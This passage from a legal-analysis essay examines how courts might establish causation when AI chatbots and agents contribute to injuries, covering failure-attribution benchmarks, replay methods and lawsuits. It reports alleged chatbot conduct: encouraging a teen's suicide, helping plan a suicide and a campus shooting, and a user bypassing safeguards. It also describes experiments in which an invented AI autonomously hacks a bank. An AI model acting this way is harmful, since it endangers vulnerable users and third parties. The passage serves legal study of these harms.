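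The lower bound is above one half exactly when p is more than twice q. Some courts therefore ask whether the defendant's conduct more than doubled the risk. When families blamed the anti-nausea drug Bendectin for birth defects, a U.S. federal appeals court required evidence of a more than doubled risk in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995). The Supreme Court of Texas took a similar approach in *Merrell Dow v. Havner* (1997), but said a single study showing a doubled risk would not be enough. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), the UK Supreme Court refused to apply the rule to mesothelioma, and its judges disagreed about how far statistics alone could prove what caused one person's disease.

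The missing instruction multiplied the risk by only 1.5, so the customer would lose under a doubling rule. But causation may still be likely when the risk less than doubles, because the upper bound on its probability can be as high as 1. A court that requires the risk to double assumes, in effect, that the precaution never turns a harmless result into a harmful one. That assumption is plausible for many safety measures but less so for prompts, since an extra instruction can make a model misread a question it would otherwise have handled well.

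AI evidence is better than most medical statistics in one respect. A drug study compares groups of different people, while an expert can put this customer's exact question to the chatbot thousands of times. Repeating the question makes the estimates of p and q very precise, but it does not narrow the gap between the bounds.

A claimant can avoid this dispute by finding a breach whose correction would have removed the risk. If the pharmacy should have installed a filter that blocks every reply about mixing medicines, then q is 0 and the probability of necessity is 1, whatever one thinks about the draw.

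### Finding the decisive step

When several agents work together for dozens of steps, an investigator also has to decide which step to change. Most research on this starts from Who&When, a benchmark introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). It contains 184 logs of failed runs on web-browsing and reasoning tasks. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 126 of the logs come from automatically generated teams of agents and average about 9 steps, while the other 58 come from hand-built teams and average about 52 steps.

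People marked the decisive error in each log, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. This is the but-for test with an added rule that picks the earliest of several but-for causes. Researchers then give the log to a language model acting as a judge. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the two usual scores. Step accuracy is how often the judge names the right step. Agent accuracy is how often it names the right agent, which is easier because one agent may take many steps.

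*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that the first judges named the right step in 25.5 percent of logs in one part of the benchmark and 8.8 percent in the other. Newer methods give the judge more help. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents CHIEF, which turns the log into a diagram of which steps depended on which. DCFA does something similar. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) combines DuoTrace, which filters out irrelevant detail, with a judging method called CORRECT. *BLADE* (2026) examines how the agents used information.

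| Method (2026) | Step accuracy | Agent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CHIEF | 52.0 percent (automatic teams), 29.3 percent (hand-built teams) | 76.8 and 77.6 percent |
| DuoTrace with CORRECT | 50.0 percent overall | 72.3 percent overall |
| DCFA, with the best model for each part | 53.2 percent (automatic teams), 24.1 percent (hand-built teams) | Not its measure |
| BLADE | 57.6 percent, averaged over five sets of logs | 66.8 percent |

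These methods still identify the wrong step in nearly half of the logs, and in most of the long ones. Some AI judges are also given the correct answer to the task, as in the instructions that *CoLFA* (2026) prints. *Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) withheld the answer, and its best step accuracy on the shorter logs was 38 percent. Relying on the correct answer is less of a problem in court than in live monitoring, because people usually know the right dose by the time of a trial.

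More worryingly for a court, they also found that judges often blame agents that check or retrieve information late in a run, because earlier mistakes first become visible there. In the hospital overdose, the same bias would count against the nurse.

The benchmark's marked answers are also open to dispute. In one log, a team of agents overlooks a requirement that a place be within five minutes' walk. Wang, Wu and colleagues point out that the fault might lie with the coordinating agent or with the agent that searched the web. If correcting either agent's error would have prevented the failure, both errors are but-for causes, yet the benchmark accepts only the earlier one.

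Many failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif studied 596 failures by customer-service agents and found only 66 (11.1 percent) in which a replay could identify an action that made success impossible. In most of the others, the agent gave up while it could still have finished the task. By convention, researchers label the point where it gave up as decisive, so a rule that always names the last step was right 67 to 96 percent of the time. A high accuracy score can therefore reflect the labelling convention more than skill at finding causes.

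### Replaying the run

Other researchers change a step and run the agents again. Shah's Causal Agent Replay keeps every step before the one under study, samples that step again and lets the agent continue. It repeats this many times and compares how often the outcome is bad. It can also force a particular action, change what a tool returned, edit the agent's history or replace the model.

Redrawing one step also redraws every later step, so an early, irrelevant step can seem important because the later, decisive one came out differently. Shah therefore blames the *latest* step at which a redraw still changes the outcome. Who&When blames the *earliest* decisive error, so two experts using published methods could blame different agents for the same failure.

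Shah uses Shapley values to divide responsibility for failures that need two mistakes. In a test where two steps contributed equally, the method gave them 0.44 and 0.45, close to the correct answer. But Shah tested it only on small artificial models whose causes were already known, so there is no accuracy figure for real agents.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) adds a placebo control that courts should insist on. The agents in the study do back-office work for an imaginary online shop, such as issuing refunds. After a failure, a language model reads the log and proposes one replacement action. The computer restores the exact situation before that step, makes the replacement, and lets the same agent continue five times. It also runs five "placebo" continuations with the agent's original action. The score is the difference in success rates between the two sets of runs.

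The placebo, which replayed the original action at a random step, led to success 27.7 percent of the time. Without that comparison, an expert would credit a correction with successes that would have happened anyway. The same mistake can make a useless instruction look like a safeguard. On 62 failures, the best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo. The gain was 42.9 points for GPT-6 Astra and 36.1 for Claude Fable 5.1, which ran at less than its top reasoning effort. None of the differences among the 13 models was statistically reliable.

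Canale and Soulis kept only failures that the agent tended to repeat, so their results are little help in understanding a rare error that injures one person. A successful repair also does not prove that the original step was at fault. A good swimmer on the beach might have saved someone whom the lifeguard ignored, but that does not make the swimmer responsible for the drowning.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, used replays to check AI judges. They restarted 47 failed runs by a programming agent from many points, about 331 times per run, to estimate how the agent's chance of success changed during each run. Four judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, then read the logs. They named the step where the chance fell most in only 7 of their 188 answers. The chance did not fall at 66 percent of the steps they blamed. A human annotator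 did little better, as the chance did not fall at 5 of the 10 blamed steps that the researchers tested.

These curves also show each step's share of the failure. If the chance of success falls from 0.6 to 0.5, then to 0.1, then to 0, the three steps account for 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6 of the loss. Like the loss-of-a-chance doctrine, this method measures how much each step changed the chance of success, but does not establish what would have happened otherwise on this occasion.

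A replay is useful only if it recreates the original situation. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 situations in which an agent's tools sometimes failed at random. Five replays from each saved copy always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 situations when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 percent of the time. They differed because the copies omitted the position in the sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, every replay matched the original. An expert therefore can't prove that replays match what happened just by showing that they agree with one another. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also reviewed replay methods and found no reports of how closely any method's replays matched the original run.

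A judge model's reading of a log can help investigators decide where to look, but it is too unreliable to prove causation. Wang, Wang and colleagues say that their method is a diagnostic aid, not a mechanism for judgment or accountability. Controlled replays of the actual system are much better evidence. They can show how far a breach raised the risk, provided the expert first shows that an unchanged replay matches the log. The court must still decide whether it can infer from that raised risk that the breach caused the particular injury.

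### When nobody can run it again

A replay requires the same model, and companies regularly retire or update the models they host. A claimant in England normally has three years to sue for a personal injury, and by the time they do, the version that caused the injury may be gone. Testing its successor would only show how a different product behaves.

They also need a complete log. For the pharmacy's chatbot, the log must include the hidden instructions, the earlier conversation, any documents the chatbot looked up, the temperature and the model version. An agent's log must also include every tool's response. A court can't order a company to disclose records it never kept. Even good logs are sometimes not enough. Shen and colleagues could exactly reconstruct only 70 of the 94 runs they tried, because the others printed values that changed each time. Runs in which agents send real payments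 or emails are even harder to reconstruct, and Shah's method covers only simulated tools.

Claims about training are the hardest to test. Suppose the hospital patient says that the developer trained the dosing tool on badly checked records. That breach would have affected the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), and changing the prompt can't undo it. Beckers leaves changes to a model's parameters for future work. Pona and colleagues explain that the Gumbel-max method can compare two sets of weights using the same random numbers. But someone must first produce the weights that careful training would have given.

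That means retraining the tool on corrected records, which may be very expensive for a large model. Retraining also involves chance, for example in the order of the training data, so two equally careful attempts may produce tools that recommend different doses for this patient. The expert would have to train several tools and report how many made the error.

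## When a person chooses between the AI's output and the harm

A chatbot's output can lead to a physical injury only if a person acts on it. In several recent lawsuits, a user's decision came between the output and a death. Even if replays proved that a careful chatbot would have written something else and that nobody would then have died, the company could still argue that the user chose to act.

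Lawyers call a person's choice made after the AI's output and before the harm an intervening act if it may relieve the earlier actor of liability. The doctrine is part of proximate cause, so it matters only once a court has found that the earlier conduct was a factual cause of the harm.

### When a later choice relieves the earlier actor

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who sets a bomb against a prison wall to free some inmates, knowing that the blast will almost certainly kill a guard. He lights the fuse and leaves, but the fuse goes out. A stranger relights it for the pleasure of seeing an explosion, and the guard dies. Under the standard doctrine, the man who planted the bomb did not legally cause the death. The same is true if lightning relights the fuse, because freak natural events can also break the chain of causation.

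In Moore's account of the cases, a later person's act relieves the defendant only if that person:

- acts after the defendant and contributes significantly to the harm;
- has a motive that the defendant did not supply;
- is highly culpable, usually because they intend the harm (carelessness is not enough);
- acts voluntarily, and not because of threats, necessity or a legal duty;
- is a responsible agent, which excludes people who are very young, insane or very drunk.

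The nurse in the hospital overdose was careless at most, so the nurse's choice to give the dose does not relieve the tool's developer of liability. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan a killing meets most of the conditions for relieving the developer, and the remaining dispute is whether the chatbot supplied the motive.

Some courts also ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the later act. Foreseeability matters most when the later act is the danger that made the earlier conduct careless. In *Reeves v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (1999), London police failed to take proper precautions for a prisoner they knew was a suicide risk, and he took his own life. The House of Lords held that his choice did not relieve the police of liability, because they had a duty to guard against that choice. It halved the damages because he was of sound mind and shared the responsibility.

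Courts are also reluctant to treat a decision as free when the defendant's wrong impaired the person's judgment. In *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008), a factory machine badly injured a worker, who became severely depressed and took his own life six years later. The House of Lords held his employer liable for the death. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as an intervening act, but they make exceptions in similar cases.

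Criminal courts can decline to hold a defendant responsible for harm to an adult who freely chose the risk. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), a man prepared a syringe of heroin for another adult, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords held that this was not manslaughter, because the user had made a free and informed choice. In *Burrage*, Joshua Banka also injected himself, but the U.S. Supreme Court decided the case on factual cause alone.

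### Can the tests of causation explain the doctrine?

Let B be 1 if the man plants the bomb, R be 1 if the stranger relights the fuse, and E be 1 if the bomb explodes. Then E = min(B, R). The same equation describes the case of the unlit lorry and the inattentive driver. In both cases each factor is a but-for cause, and so a cause under the NESS test and the Halpern–Pearl definition. Yet the stranger's act relieves the bomber of liability, while the driver's carelessness does not relieve whoever left the lorry unlit. The equation cannot explain this difference, because it would be the same if R stood for a crime, an accident or a bolt of lightning.

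Halpern and Hitchcock try to explain it with normality. In their example, Anne carelessly spills petrol and Bob sets it alight with a cigarette. The law counts Anne as a cause of the fire if Bob was merely careless, but not if he wanted to start one. Under their graded definition, a cause is stronger when the alternative that reveals it is more normal:

| What Bob did | Alternative that reveals Anne as a cause | Alternative that reveals Bob as a cause |
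|---|---|---|
| Dropped the cigarette carelessly | No spill, but Bob is still careless | A spill, but Bob is careful |
| Threw it to start a fire | No spill, but Bob still wants a fire | A spill, but Bob does not want a fire |

In the first row, each alternative contains one careless person, so neither cause is clearly stronger. In the second row, the alternative for Anne contains a would-be arsonist, while the alternative for Bob contains only a careless spill. Malice is less normal than carelessness, so Bob is the stronger cause.

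This approach also helps explain why it matters who supplied the motive. If Anne had talked Bob into arson, removing her conduct would remove his malice too, and the resulting world would be entirely normal. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that talked a user into violence would be a stronger cause of it than one that answered questions from a user who had already decided to commit it.

Grading fits the prison bomb case less well. A world with no bomb, but with a stranger who would happily set one off, is surely no more abnormal than a world where a bomb sits against a prison wall and the stranger leaves it alone. The bomber therefore comes out as at least as strong a cause as the stranger, although the law relieves the bomber of liability. Grading also makes Anne only a weaker cause, so a court would still have to decide how weak a cause must be before liability ends.

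The degree of blame captures the rule about foreseeability better. It averages over what the earlier actor should have expected, so it falls when the later act was unlikely. But it depends only on that probability, so if a careless passer-by and an arsonist were equally likely to set fire to the petrol, Anne's degree of blame would be the same in both cases, although the law distinguishes between them.

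The main idea behind the doctrine is that a responsible adult's free choice belongs to that adult, and neither measure contains this idea. Hart and Honoré found it in everyday talk about causes. In their view, a free, informed and voluntary action starts a new causal chain and reduces whatever came before it to a background condition. Others think courts simply prefer to place liability on the worst wrongdoer. On either view, the doctrine rests on a judgment about human responsibility that someone has to add to a causal model.

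### *Garcia* and *Raine*

*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal post, predicts that negligence and wrongful death claims over chatbots will probably be decided on causation and depend heavily on the facts of each case. No court has yet made a finding on causation in either of the two best-known cases about suicide.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. Character Technologies' app, Character.AI, lets people talk with invented characters. According to the allegations set out in the ruling by the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Sewell started using the app in April 2023, became addicted within a couple of months and grew withdrawn. Many of the characters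 insisted that they were real people. In his last exchange with one, he asked what it would think if he could come home to it right then, and it encouraged him to.

The complaint also includes facts that a defence lawyer could use. A therapist had diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder, and his parents had confiscated his phone five days before his death. But the therapist blamed social media without knowing about the app, so the diagnosis is weak evidence about the app's role.

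The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the claims and that the app was not a product. Google added that it had neither made nor distributed the app. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed the wrongful death, negligence and product liability claims to proceed and dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025). At that stage she had to treat the allegations as true, so she did not decide whether the app caused the death. Goldman suggested in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one might give claimants false hope.

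The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause. The settlement came before a jury could consider whether a distressed 14-year-old had made a free choice. His age and condition would have made it hard to argue that he had.

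OpenAI has disputed causation in *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in 2025. In their complaint, his family called the death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. They allege that ChatGPT discussed methods with him and helped him plan, and that OpenAI's monitoring flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by Adam, while ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times.

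OpenAI responded in November 2025 that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT" (Carrier Management, 2025). It said that he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI also said that he broke its rules by using ChatGPT without a parent's permission, using it for self-harm and bypassing its safety measures.

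The evidence about his earlier thoughts is relevant to factual cause if it suggests that he would have died anyway. His family could reply that he had lived with those thoughts for years. If he would not have died without the chatbot, his vulnerability would not normally excuse OpenAI, because defendants must take their victims as they find them. This rule, which Moore lists among his facts about legal causation, applies even to a very unusual condition that the defendant could not have known about.

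The 100 referrals are evidence that OpenAI took some care. They may also suggest that one more referral would have changed nothing. But the court has to consider what would have happened without the alleged breach, and a careful system might have ended the conversations or alerted a parent instead.

The rule-breaking argument comes closest to the doctrine of intervening acts, since it relies on the user's own choice. It is weak if OpenAI should have expected teenagers to ignore the rules and get around the safeguards. A choice can hardly relieve a defendant whose duty was to guard against it, as with the prisoner in London. A court could still reduce the damages because of the user's choice.

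### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University and wounded several others. In May 2026 Vandana Joshi, the widow of Tiru Chabba, one of the victims, sued OpenAI and the Florida State student accused of the shooting. The student had pleaded not guilty to murder, according to JBizNews' *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged ChatGPT Role in Florida State University Mass Shooting*.

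The complaint, *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), alleges that he talked with ChatGPT for months about his loneliness, extremist politics, guns and earlier school shootings. ChatGPT allegedly flattered him, explained how to use his weapons and told him when the student union was busiest. The complaint says that any thinking human would have concluded that he was planning an attack, but that ChatGPT never flagged the conversations for human review.

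OpenAI denied wrongdoing (Fortune, 2026). In September it asked the court to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plan and had no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October Joshi told the court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

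If the allegations are true, each alleged failure has to be tested with its own counterfactual. Joshi has to show that her husband would have lived, which is easier than showing that there would have been no attack, because he might have lived if the attack had come at a quieter hour. The advice about the shotgun probably did not contribute to his death, because the complaint says that the shotgun failed to fire and the gunman switched to a handgun. Human review would have helped only if a reviewer had understood the danger and the police had acted in time. That is more plausible if months of conversations should have raised the alarm than if only the conversations on the day of the attack should have.

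The choice of test may matter for the advice about busy hours. If the gunman would have found the same information elsewhere had ChatGPT refused to answer, then its answer was not a but-for cause. The NESS test and the Halpern–Pearl definition could still count the answer as a cause, because he did not look elsewhere, just as the nurse did not misread the chart.

Even if OpenAI's conduct was a factual cause, the attack itself looks like a textbook intervening act. Joshi offers two answers in her complaint. She alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman's delusions and emboldened him, which would mean his motive was not wholly independent. She also alleges that OpenAI should have realised that what he was typing would lead to mass casualties.

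The two sides mean different things by foreseeability. OpenAI says it could not have known this user's plan, while Joshi said when she sued that it was "only a matter of time before it happened again". Both could be right. If one conversation in ten million helps someone plan an attack, a company whose chatbot holds a billion conversations should expect about 100 such conversations, but it can't predict which ones. Courts usually require only the general kind of harm to be foreseeable, which favours Joshi. But they are more hesitant to hold one person liable for another's crime, and a judge may require warning signs from the particular user. OpenAI had those signs in its records, whether or not any employee read them.

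The complaint also quotes Florida's attorney general, who said that if ChatGPT were a person, "it would be facing charges for murder". A person who knowingly helps a killer is normally an accomplice. Accomplice liability exists partly because courts hesitate to say that the helper caused what the killer freely chose to do, but it usually requires an intention to help. Florida's own civil suit accuses OpenAI of aiding and abetting mass shooters, according to WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. That theory depends less on causation, but the state may struggle to prove that anyone at the company knew about the plan.

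More cases are coming. A survivor of the FSU shooting sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). In one week of October, OpenAI faced 13 new complaints on various grounds, eight of them from state attorneys general (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

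### How people assign cause along the chain

If a case like these reaches a jury, the jurors' intuitions about choice may matter a great deal. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado studied such intuitions in five experiments with almost 700 British and American participants. Participants read a short invented story about an AI that hacked bank accounts. They rated each party from 0 to 100 on causality, blame and foreseeability, and estimated how likely the losses would have been without that party's contribution.

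In the first experiment, 50 people read that a user asked an AI to "generate money quickly" and that the AI decided to hack a bank. They gave the AI an average causality rating of 80.4 and the user 42.2. They put the chance of the same losses at 16.1 without the AI and 38.3 without the user, even though the story said the user's request had triggered the hack.

The second experiment, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided for itself. When the user told it to hack the bank, participants gave the user a higher causality rating (82) than the AI (62.2). When the user asked only for money, they rated the AI higher (79.5) than the user (50.9). The ratings hardly changed, at 78.1 for the AI and 48 for the user, when the user only mentioned needing funds for a political campaign and the AI chose both the goal and the method.

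The third experiment recruited 160 people and swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a person carried out the hack. The table compares the causality ratings with those from the second experiment:

| Who instructs whom | Instruction | Instructor's rating | Hacker's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person instructs AI | Hack the bank | 82.0 | 62.2 |
| AI instructs person | Hack the bank | 56.3 | 84.4 |
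| Person instructs AI | Make money | 50.9 | 79.5 |
| AI instructs person | Make money | 27.4 | 92.7 |

People rated the human higher in either role when the instruction was to hack the bank, but when it was only to make money, they rated whoever chose the crime higher. Carro and Lagnado attribute this mainly to autonomy, since people may see an AI that follows orders as a tool but expect a human to refuse.

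The design makes it hard to separate the effect of the AI's autonomy from that of the user's innocence, because a user who asks for money is innocent, unlike one who orders a crime, and also leaves the AI much more to decide. Either difference could explain the user's lower rating. Innocence seems to matter more, since the ratings stayed about the same in the version where the AI also chose its goal and was therefore much more independent.

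Another experiment added a developer who either released the AI despite knowing that it could attack banks or never ran the security tests. Participants gave the developer high causality ratings in both versions. The developer's rating did not differ significantly from the user's when the user ordered the hack, or from the AI's when the AI chose to hack. Adding the developer hardly changed the AI's ratings but lowered the user's, especially when the user had asked only for money.

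In the last experiment, the story divided the AI into a language model that planned the hack and a software tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, the tool scored 78.4, the model 68.7 and the user 25. The user's earlier rating was 50.9, about twice as high, although the user had done nothing differently. A lawyer defending a user would therefore have good reason to describe the AI's components one by one.

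### What a court can learn from invented stories

These results may help lawyers predict how jurors will react and help judges write clearer instructions. They cannot show who ought to be liable, because Moore's objection to relying on ordinary people's concept of cause applies to them too. They are more relevant if Hart and Honoré are right that the doctrine of intervening acts comes from everyday ideas about cause. Even then, a court would need a reason to follow an intuition that changes when the same machine is described as two parts.

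The stories also settle facts that the parties would dispute at trial. In them, the AI "took the initiative" and decided "autonomously", whereas a claimant's expert might say that it followed patterns from its training. Participants did not hear evidence, receive legal instructions or deliberate with other jurors. Carro and Lagnado warn that the findings may not apply in other settings or countries.

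Most of the stories also reverse the order of events in the chatbot cases, with a person speaking first and an AI acting last. The role-swap experiment is closer to those cases because the AI tells a person to commit the crime. The AI scored 56.3, so participants did not disregard its role just because the person chose to act. But that person was an adult robbing a bank, so the result is weak evidence of how people would judge a case involving a teenager in distress.

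### Could an AI agent's own choice break the chain?

An AI agent that hacks a bank on its own initiative acts after its developer and contributes significantly to the harm, but it fails most of the other conditions for an intervening act. Its goals come from training and instructions that people supplied, the law does not recognise it as culpable, and it is not a responsible agent. A developer would have to persuade a court to extend the doctrine, or to compare the agent with something else.

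| The court compares the agent's choice to | Does the choice relieve the developer? | Effect on developers |
|---|---|---|
| The working of a tool | No | They answer for harm that their carelessness or a defect caused, however independent the agent |
| The act of a young child | No | They must take care over what they allow the agent to do |
| A natural event | Only if it was freakish | They benefit when the agent does something nobody could have expected |
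| The free act of an adult | Often, if it was not foreseeable | They benefit from making agents more independent |

Treating the agent as a free adult would have the worst consequences, because a developer could then reduce its liability by giving its agents more freedom and less supervision, and the injured person could not sue the agent instead. The comparison with a natural event is more reasonable, but developers would rarely benefit from it. A developer that releases an agent for its ability to find its own ways to reach a goal can hardly call every unexpected method a freak event.

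The developer could remain liable even if, as a defender might argue, future agents could reason about right and wrong well enough to count as responsible. Employers are liable for many wrongs that their employees freely choose to commit at work, and a court or legislature could apply the same rule to AI agents. The experiments suggest that jurors might accept this, since participants judged the developer to be highly causal even when the AI chose the crime.

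The user's choice is a more promising defence for developers. If a responsible adult with an independent motive tells an agent to rob a bank, a developer that took reasonable precautions has a good case for escaping liability. A developer that knew its agent could rob banks and released it without safeguards has a much weaker case, because the risk of such a crime is what made the release careless. California's AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, but they can still argue that a person's choice caused it.
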